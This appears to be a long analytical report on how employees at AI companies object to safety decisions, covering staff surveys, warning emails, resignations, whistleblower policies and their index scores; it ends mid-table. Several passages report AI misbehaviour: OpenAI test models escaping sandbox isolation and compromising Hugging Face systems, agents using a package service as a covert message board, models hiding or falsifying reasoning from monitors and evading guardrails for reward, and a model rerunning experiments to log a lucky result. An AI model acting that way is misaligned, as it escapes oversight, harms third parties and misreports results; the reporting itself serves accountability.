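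The share of high answers was 28 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first round for Opus 4.6. In groups this small, one person's answer moves the result by about six points, so the lower share does not show that staff found the stronger model less capable. But a survey that cannot detect a large jump in capability is not much use for telling when a model crosses a threshold.

Anthropic considered the survey results consistent with the model not being a drop-in replacement. In *Claude Mythos the System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being one, and he thought they did not. This criticism is fair, since results from a group of 18 can be consistent with both possibilities.

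The survey mattered less by then. Version 3 of the RSP had replaced the entry-level threshold with a higher one, which a model could meet by doubling the pace of AI progress or by substituting for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic based its finding that Mythos Preview fell short mainly on a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work. The company called this judgment informed but conceded that its basis was hard to make "legible". Employees who disagree in such conversations have even less assurance that their views will be counted than those who fill in a survey.

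To support the judgment, Anthropic published examples of the model's failures. In one, after optimizing some code, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly rerunning identical code hoping for a better measurement. It then recorded a lucky result as a new best. Anthropic rightly presented this as poor research practice. Following up only on unwelcome survey answers has a similar flaw, because the extra measurements can move the result in only one direction.

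METR had recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "less than 1 percent" or a free choice of percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to describe how long respondents had used the model, and to track leading indicators such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research. The Mythos Preview survey had two more respondents than the previous one, and Anthropic's short account of it omits the answer options and the respondents' experience with the model. METR sent its first list of criticisms only on March 25, so the survey shows little about whether Anthropic would take the advice. Anthropic began measuring how fast its models were improving across many benchmarks, but described such trends as noisy and backward-looking, so they do not really meet METR's request for leading indicators.

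For its next models, Anthropic relied less on asking staff for a number:

| Model | Main evidence on automated research | Minority staff answers published? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | Survey of 16, with five asked again | Yes, in the system card but not in the risk report |
| Mythos Preview, April | The officer's judgment, the capability trend and a survey of 18 | Yes |
| Opus 4.8, May | Comparison with the more capable Mythos Preview | No survey cited in the summary |
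| Mythos 5, June | Internal use, the capability trend and tests by METR | No survey cited in the summary |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 argues that the model was no more capable than Mythos Preview. The finding therefore relied on Anthropic's earlier judgment of Mythos Preview, which it had made with less confidence than for any previous model. Anthropic could not use that argument for Mythos 5, which was more capable than Mythos Preview, so it assessed the threshold again and reported that METR's tests supported its conclusion.

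By August, Anthropic also had a scored test of how well a model could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for a newer model that Anthropic uses only internally. Sending staff direct messages can't lower a test score, but Anthropic still has to decide what score would count as replacing a researcher, and its staff may disagree about that as much as they did about Opus 4.6.

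## Warnings raised inside companies before tests and releases

Anthropic asked its survey respondents for their views. In most of the disputes that have become public, employees were not asked, so an employee had to decide to object and work out whom to tell. In the most serious recent case, two OpenAI employees warned executives about how the company tested its new models, months before models being tested broke into another company's systems.

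### The emails about monitoring

The New York Times reported on September 29, 2026, that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. According to the employees, the company then added no security protocols. Business Standard also published the article, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

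The Times saw the messages, so the exchange is well documented. The claim that nothing changed afterward comes only from the two employees, who spoke anonymously.

The headline's "ignored" is slightly unfair, because the employees did get an answer, which OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee. But in the reported exchange, the executives responded to an objection about monitoring by discussing the release date. They did not argue that the monitoring was good enough or that the tests were safe without it. Either argument would have required them to find out which tests ran unmonitored and what the models could access.

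An OpenAI spokesperson replied to the Times in general terms, saying that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and needs to improve faster, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese-language summary of the article (杨, 2026). Staff also told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not deeply involved. The emails may therefore have gone to the right people for a security matter without reaching the person who makes the final decisions under the Preparedness Framework.

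### Whether the incident proved them right

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards and tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the models reached the internet on July 8 through a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. They searched for material that would help them pass the test, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed its involvement two days later.

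OpenAI's findings support the two employees on the main point. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors reading its models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

That estimate is probably somewhat generous. During its investigation, OpenAI used hindsight to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behavior, so a monitor installed in response to the emails might have missed some of it. The full emails are also not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the employees asked for this type of monitoring or had these tests in mind.

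OpenAI had other warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the software service as an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on June 27, which responders traced to a security test. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity knocked the service offline, OpenAI opened a security incident and made repairs, but the leaders of the response did not know about the message board. The tests resumed on July 7, a day before the models escaped.

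OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its shorter post, it wrote "should have", which admits a mistake that the technical report does not.

The technical report's history of the weeks before the incident covers the May observation and the June alert but mentions no emails from employees. The omission may be innocent, since the report is mostly about exploits and controls, but it would lead a reader to conclude that OpenAI's problem was getting information to the people in charge. If the Times is right, the two employees' warning had already reached top executives, who chose to keep the schedule, so better escalation would not have helped.

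OpenAI's remedies mostly address the first problem. OpenAI is writing rules on which model behaviors staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. These rules should help a team like the one that noticed the message board in May. They would be less useful to the two employees who sent the emails, because their reported complaint was that OpenAI would not see misbehavior if it happened.

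### Older complaints about OpenAI's security

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said some employees raised security concerns with OpenAI's top leaders and board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive technical information. One reason was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

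OpenAI employees got their concern to the board, which is usually the hard part, but some still came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and does not store model weights in the shared repository.

The company has since restricted access to sensitive work. In August, according to one of the sources, it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve security infrastructure. The reassignment came only weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which is a more likely cause than the employees' complaints from 2022.

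In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Some former employees told reporters they were not surprised. A court filing also alleges that the engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, which is closer to what the former employees had warned about than a hidden recording device.

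### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's leaders set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, and the company invited employees to a launch party before it began testing the model under a recently adopted protocol for catastrophic risks. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet that date. The Decoder quoted one of the three people as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

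OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it recognized that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously as a company representative, said the team had done all the tests, but on a compressed schedule. According to The Verge, the tests took one week, and the representative said that OpenAI was rethinking its approach because this was "just not the best way to do it".

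The two sides therefore agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether a complete set of hurried tests counts as a proper process. Ruth would recognize the problem, because a rushed team is likely to go without longer time limits and better search tools, yet its final score may look the same as one from a careful test.

It is less clear whether anyone formally objected. Published accounts describe pressure and dismay, but no memo asking for a delay and no executive refusing one. Staff may have protested in meetings, or they may have assumed that protesting was pointless. No harm from GPT-4o has shown that their concerns were right, although a team can be right that a test was inadequate even if the model turns out to be safe. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, told the Post in a story carried by the Sun Journal that outsiders had "no meaningful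 assurances" that companies followed their internal policies faithfully.

### Getting around the deployment safety board

Before OpenAI adopted its current procedures, it and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Staff have described two occasions when someone bypassed the board or tried to.

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said publicly that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article that reported it, and that Microsoft denied the claim.

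Former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell has since supported his account in sworn testimony. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in the spring of 2026, she said that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing in India before the safety board had evaluated it. TechCrunch reported that Campbell did not think this model was a huge risk, but wanted the company to set strong precedents so that people could rely on its processes when the technology became more powerful.

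Campbell was reporting noncompliance more than dissenting, because the objection was to skipping the review and not to its result. But skipping a review also takes away a chance to dissent. An evaluator who thought the model was unsafe would have prepared her case for a meeting held after users had the model.

The deployment in India was among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly remove Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, but his removal came too late to affect the test.

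The other occasion involved Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In a video deposition shown at the same trial, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that what he and Altman were saying was "not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). She said she did not believe Altman had told her the truth. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

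Murati's objection may have restored a safety review that the company was about to skip. According to tokenfeed's *the ceo of the ai safety company allegedly lied about ai safety*, she made sure that the model went through the board anyway. Tokenfeed is a weak source for such an important detail, and its account does not establish whether the review changed the model or its release date.

Murati's rank probably made the difference, because she could ask the general counsel directly and expect a straight answer. If Ruth's manager told her that the lawyers had waived a review, she would have to decide whether to question her manager's word, and then find a lawyer willing to discuss it.

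### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, raised his concerns through more channels than anyone else in these cases. In late 2023 he found a way around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image model that Microsoft used in its image generator, later called Copilot Designer. The generator was already public, so Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw it. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Microsoft acknowledged his concerns and referred him to OpenAI, but would not withdraw the product.

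When he heard nothing back from OpenAI, Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking its board to suspend the model. Microsoft's legal department told him to delete the letter, and he did. He then wrote to members of Congress and, in March, to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. His examples included violent and sexual images the tool produced from fairly innocent prompts.

Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies and had strong internal reporting channels. OpenAI said the technique Jones had reported did not bypass its safety systems. Within days of CNBC's story, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had criticized. The change was much smaller than he had asked for, and it came after about three months of internal complaints and two days of publicity.

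His case also shows why referring a concern to another company can be a poor response. Microsoft sold the product and OpenAI made the model, so each had some reason to see the problem as the other's responsibility. Microsoft's current framework would still not guarantee him a reply.

### Bard, and other companies

The best-documented case of an objection changing a release may be at Google. In April 2023, the New York Times reported that two employees whose job was to review AI products had tried to stop the launch of Bard, Google's first public chatbot, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. They put their concerns in a risk evaluation, but people familiar with the matter told the Times that the head of their group removed their recommendation and played down the risks.

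She disputed this. She said the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

If Google's explanation is accurate, the reviewers did not stop the launch but influenced how the company carried it out. Whichever account of the editing is correct, a senior executive who read only the final evaluation would not have learned that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. Anthropic's current policy could allow the same problem, because it does not require anyone to forward staff comments word for word.

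The known warnings at Meta concern its companion chatbots. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that staff in several departments had raised concerns, including that Meta was not protecting minors from sexual conversations with the chatbots. Meta called the newspaper's tests contrived but added some restrictions. The testimony TechCrunch described from the Musk trial revealed little about xAI, which Musk founded. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

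It is unclear whether anyone warned Anthropic before the three cybersecurity incidents involving its models that it disclosed in July 2026. The earliest had gone undetected for about three months. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that such a thing could happen. In a letter of September 2, Casar (2026) said Anthropic had not fully answered this and other questions. He also asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23, when the company began its review.

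Anthropic's incomplete answer does not show that somebody gave a warning. The company may still have been looking, and a large company cannot easily confirm that no employee ever raised a concern. But Casar's question is worth asking after any incident, including those at Google and Meta, which have also disclosed that models got out of their test environments.

### Why successful objections are hard to find

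These cases might suggest that companies usually reject internal objections. They cannot support that conclusion, because of how they became public.

| Case | How outsiders learned of it | Effect on the test or release |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Employees spoke to reporters, who saw the emails | None, according to the employees |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Anonymous sources | The launch went ahead, and OpenAI said it was rethinking its process |
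| GPT-4 in India | A former employee, then court testimony | The test began before the review |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Court testimony | Murati reportedly had the model reviewed |
| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | Jones's own letters | Microsoft blocked some prompts after press coverage |
| Bard, 2023 | Anonymous sources | Google says it limited the release |

Staff rarely tell reporters when a manager listens to their warning. If Ruth's team lead had read her two pages, agreed, and rerun the whole test, the test would have improved and nobody outside the company would have heard about it. The case in which Murati apparently succeeded became public only through a lawsuit about something else.

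The known cases could overstate how often companies reject staff objections. Suppose that staff raise 100 objections in a year and companies accept 80 of them. If one in ten rejected objections becomes public, but only one in a hundred accepted ones does, outsiders would hear, on average, about 2 rejected objections and 0.8 accepted ones. Roughly 70 percent of the known cases would then be rejections. If companies accepted only 20 objections, the share would be about 98 percent. Nobody knows the real rates of disclosure, and six cases are far too few to tell whether a company usually accepts objections or rarely does.

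Hindsight also distorts which warnings become known. After an incident, reporters look for employees who predicted it, and in a company with thousands of staff they will often find some. They have much less reason to look for people who warned of something that never happened, so the known warnings probably make dissenters look more accurate than they are. An executive who received the two emails about monitoring may have received ten others that month about different dangers, all urging delay.

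The record also omits objections that employees never raised, some perhaps out of fear. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. Two of them had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to the incident or to their contact with METR, which was auditing it. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which he described as part of his job. The three wrote that their colleagues were now "afraid to speak" up. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but employees who believe the three may be less willing to raise warnings.

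## Disagreement taken outside the company

The three safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October made their case publicly afterwards. Other employees have gone public when they resigned, signed open letters, or spoken anonymously to reporters. Their complaints have mostly been about the company's priorities, and seldom about a determination like the one Ruth disputes.

### Leaving over priorities

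Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had been disagreeing with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with him, had announced his departure a few days earlier and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. The company then dissolved the team.

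Leike did not name a model or dispute a test result. GPT-4o had come out that same week after its compressed tests, and he may have meant those tests by "processes", but he did not say so. Outsiders therefore could not check his complaint against a framework, and OpenAI could respond without defending any particular decision.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's safety processes. Altman was to lead it, and Morris (2024) noted in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that his role could attract scrutiny, given Leike's criticisms. The committee became independent that September.

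Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic is harder to interpret. Sharma had worked on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. His last day was February 9, 2026, two days before the date of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, but his resignation letter, which he republished in *Why I Left Anthropic*, mentions neither that model nor any determination. He praised his colleagues' willingness to make difficult decisions and criticized the company in part of one sentence. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, including at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

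According to a footnote, Sharma had discussed these pressures in two internal documents, one of them about strengthening the company's safety mission through "internal transparency and accountability". He would have liked to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented it, so outsiders cannot find out what he proposed or whether anyone replied.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on September 8 with a post saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than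 100 million people overnight.

In an interview the next day, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he may not have had much chance to see corners being cut. He left two months before his equity would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but he did not allege a breach or dispute any finding.

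### Leaving over a contract

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over Google's April 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use its AI, a decision not made under a safety framework. The contract allowed any lawful government use, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner cited failed internal efforts to add safeguards, according to a summary in the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees have publicly said they resigned over the deal.

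Turner seems to have easily found senior people to write to. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, apparently his own longer account, describes an earlier attempt in February to get Google out of the Department of Homeland Security's supply chain. A senior colleague suggested that he email the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, and he did.

A dissent procedure under Google's Frontier Safety Framework would probably not have helped him, because he objected to a customer and the terms of a sale.

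### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, less than three weeks after Leike's departure, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The four still at OpenAI withheld their names, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed openly.

The signatories did not criticize a particular model. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements meant that they could raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

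- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits
- to give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take concerns about risk to the public if they protect trade secrets
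- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The second commitment would help Ruth more than most of the channels companies have since set up, because she would not have to allege a breach. William Saunders, one of the signatories, defined a risk-related concern in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in the future. Ruth's two pages fit that definition, and an independent organization with the right expertise could follow her point about time limits. The signatories asked for a way to raise concerns but did not ask that anyone be required to answer them.

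The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept. Suppose the chief executive reads Ruth's two pages carefully, consults a biologist and still disagrees with her. She might think the process had failed, while he would say it had worked and she had lost. If she then published her setup, she could do serious harm. The signatories partly anticipated this problem by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it before going public. They did not say who should judge whether a process was adequate or had failed.

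### Agreements not to criticize

The first commitment responded to a practice that had just come to light at OpenAI. Departing employees often sign a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI's version barred former staff from ever criticizing it, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Staff who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars, according to Nordot.

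Vested equity is pay an employee has already earned, so anyone who refused to sign risked losing their own money, whereas someone who turns down an ordinary severance offer only gives up something extra. The pressure would usually be greatest on long-serving senior staff, who tend to have the most equity and to know the most. Because signers could not mention the agreement, outsiders could not tell a satisfied former employee from one who had agreed to keep quiet.

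Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that leaked documents suggested he had known, because he and other executives had signed papers containing the terms. OpenAI changed its exit contract. Altman's assurance that nobody had lost equity bears on whether the company was vindictive, but it doesn't show that the clause was harmless, because the threat could keep people quiet even if the company never carried it out.

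Anthropic now commits in its RSP not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. If an agreement contains a non-disparagement clause, the signer must remain free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. These commitments address the two worst features of OpenAI's old contract.

Staff who are free to criticize a company are still bound by confidentiality, as Sharma's footnote shows. After leaving Anthropic, Ruth could say that she thought the company had underestimated the biological risk, but she probably could not publish her forty questions, the model's score or her colleagues' reply. Anthropic could then answer that its experts had considered all the evidence, and readers would have little basis for deciding who was right. Some of that secrecy is necessary, especially in biology, but it means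 freedom to criticize helps an evaluator with a technical objection much less than it helps someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast.

Meta has drawn criticism for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, in which she accused an executive of sexual harassment and described the company's efforts to enter the Chinese market. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations. Meta took the dispute to arbitration, and the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book.

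Neither the dispute nor the order was about AI safety. Wynn-Williams left in 2017, years before Meta had a safety framework. The case is still relevant to Meta's AI staff because it shows that the company will go to arbitration to enforce such an agreement.

### More than two dozen unnamed sources

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) relied on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates". These sources described models that get around safety guardrails to earn rewards in training, and that hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them or write a misleading version of it.

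The sources described two debates. The first, over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them, is fairly close to Ruth's kind of dispute, since a framework has to settle whether a given model may be deployed. However, the article does not identify a particular determination that staff contested. The second debate, over whether to train new models at all, is mainly about strategy. Some sources also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

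An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that the company may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic also said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow more security work.

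Anthropic's first point is a strong objection to keeping the best models in-house, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. But in their quoted replies, neither company disputed that the debate was happening or addressed how many employees were worried. Anthropic announced its pause in general releases six days after the article. The timing suggests a link but does not show that staff objections caused the pause.

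With this many sources in November, it is hard to doubt that a serious debate exists. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted only one unnamed source, who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers. The larger number of sources in November makes the claim more reliable, but it does not show that concern had grown, since the reporter may have called more people.

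The sources cannot show how widely the view is held. "Many employees" could mean forty people or a majority, and worried employees have more reason than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources were outside the two companies, and people familiar with the debate may not share the more alarmed view. The article reports that some insiders think the problems can be fixed. Readers also don't know how the sources divide between the companies, how many have worked with the models, or whether some had already spoken to other newspapers.

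In July, 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI signed the public statement "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, according to a copy of the signatures (akrolsmir, 2026). If Axios had spoken to 25 people, all of them current employees who opposed release, they would equal about 3 percent of those 863 signatories. But 25 would be the minimum number of opponents, because most employees who agree with a reporter's sources never speak to the reporter. The article is therefore consistent with opposition from a small, well-informed minority, most of the research staff, or anything in between.

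The July statement's signatories can be counted, but their number does not measure how many employees disagree with their own company's safety decisions. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

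The statement was also not dissent in any ordinary sense. Its signers included Amodei, a chief executive; Summer Yue, Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk; and Coxon, a researcher who resigned in protest six weeks later. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many signers disagreed with their company. Either company could learn much more by surveying all its research staff anonymously on whether they think its newest model can be released safely, and publishing the results.

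### Whether internal channels had failed

The public resignations covered here mostly don't show that nobody inside the company would listen. Leike was a senior leader who had argued with OpenAI's leadership for a long time, so they presumably heard his case and weren't persuaded. Turner could email three chief executives, and Sharma put complaints in two documents, but little is public about what answers they received. The OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring have a stronger case that an internal channel failed them, because they raised a specific problem and got a reply about the schedule.

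There is also an argument that no internal channel, however fair, could have settled some of these disputes. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this kind of AI. *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026) likewise reports his view that safety decisions should not stay within company discussions.

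His colleagues' reactions support this reading. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also publicly agreed that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems. Both wrote under their own names while employed there. Hubinger and Coxon seem to have agreed on most of the facts, but they differed over whether it is better to stay at a company that is trying its best in a race or to leave, which an investigator could not settle even with access to every document at Anthropic.

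This argument is convincing for Coxon but less so for Leike. Complaints about priorities are often partly about individual decisions. If a company gives its evaluators one week because the launch date matters more, it has a problem with both its strategy and one model's tests, and a good channel could at least deal with the tests.

Confidentiality probably also makes public disagreement seem more about company strategy than it is. Suppose Ruth's objection fails and she resigns over it. She cannot describe the test, the score or the model, so she posts that she has lost confidence in how the company weighs safety against speed. Readers would take this for a complaint about priorities.

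## How outside assessors rate the channels for raising concerns

Confidentiality usually prevents outsiders from judging individual objections, but they can examine a company's rules for raising them. The most detailed examination is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It graded nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but not Microsoft or Amazon.

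### What the index measures

For each company, the institute looked at how much of the whistleblowing policy outsiders can read, how good the policy is, and whether staff seem able to raise concerns safely in practice. It rated quality by scoring 29 items from 0 to 10. Most of the items came from international standards and the EU's whistleblower directive, and the institute added four about AI safety.

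Its evidence came from public documents, news reports and a company survey, and ran up to June 3, 2026. xAI did not return the survey, so the institute used xAI's 2025 answers. The institute could not verify what companies said about themselves and had to assume it was true. It scored an item zero if it found no information about it.

The summer 2025 scores below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The institute published a second edition that winter.

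| Company | Policy quality, summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Governance grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 | B |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 | C- |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 | D+ |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | F |

In summer 2025 the institute also gave ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, 8.35 out of 10, so a perfect score is not a realistic target.

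A panel of outside experts assigned the letter grades, weighing the evidence as they saw fit. They also considered each company's legal structure, so Anthropic's B reflects more than its whistleblowing policy.

The evidence on culture is much thinner than the evidence on policies. At the institute's ideal company, at least 70 percent of staff would agree in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and there would have been no credible retaliation case in two years. In practice, the institute relied mostly on press reports and lawsuits. It listed no known retaliation case at Anthropic and several employment disputes at Google, including one brought by a sales employee who had reported a manager's sexual behavior. A judge later dismissed her claims. That case is weak evidence about whether an evaluator can dispute a biology test, and a company of Google's size will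 have more such lawsuits than a smaller one.

The reviewers nevertheless found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match the companies' policies. They criticized Meta most harshly, because of its non-disparagement dispute, and advised it to strengthen its whistleblower protections. The index's main recommendations for Anthropic and xAI did not mention staff objections.

None of the 29 items measures whether anyone must answer an employee who disputes a safety judgment. The closest item covers protection for reporting inadequate risk management, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored 10 on it. A company could get full marks on all 29 and still owe that employee only an update on the status of their report.

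In the survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all told the institute that their whistleblowing policies explicitly cover credible safety concerns "that may not violate specific policies". Ruth's two pages would seem to qualify. But Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of the RSP, so its answer presumably refers to the broader internal policy it also mentioned, which outsiders cannot read.

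### How OpenAI's policy became 5.4

OpenAI replaced its three-page Raising Concerns Policy with a 13-page version in January 2026. AIWI found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations on the old one. OpenAI replied that it had already been revising the policy when AIWI's comments arrived.

The revision created a separate category for AI safety concerns, including gaps in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Subject experts and senior leaders review these concerns, and the Safety and Security Committee may too. If Ruth worked at OpenAI, this would probably be her best formal route, since she could describe the short time limits as a gap in testing.

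The institute's table does not give reasons for individual scores, but several are easy to trace:

- OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The rubric asks for seven days and three months, so OpenAI got 10 on both items.
- In the survey, OpenAI did not list former employees among the people its policy protects. It got 7 for coverage.
- It also did not select misleading communications to regulators, evaluators or the public as a subject its policy covers. It got 2 on the item about deception and poor disclosure.
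- It checks on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing a case about retaliation, discrimination or harassment. The rubric asks for 12 months of monitoring, so this earned nothing.
- AIWI found no appeals process in the policy, and OpenAI got 0 for appeals.

The institute groups the items into five dimensions and averages each one. The overall score is the average of those five results.

| Dimension | OpenAI's points | Average |
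|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and access | 67 of 80 | 8.4 |
| Protection from retaliation | 52 of 70 | 7.4 |
| Investigation | 28 of 50 | 5.6 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 of 50 | 0 |
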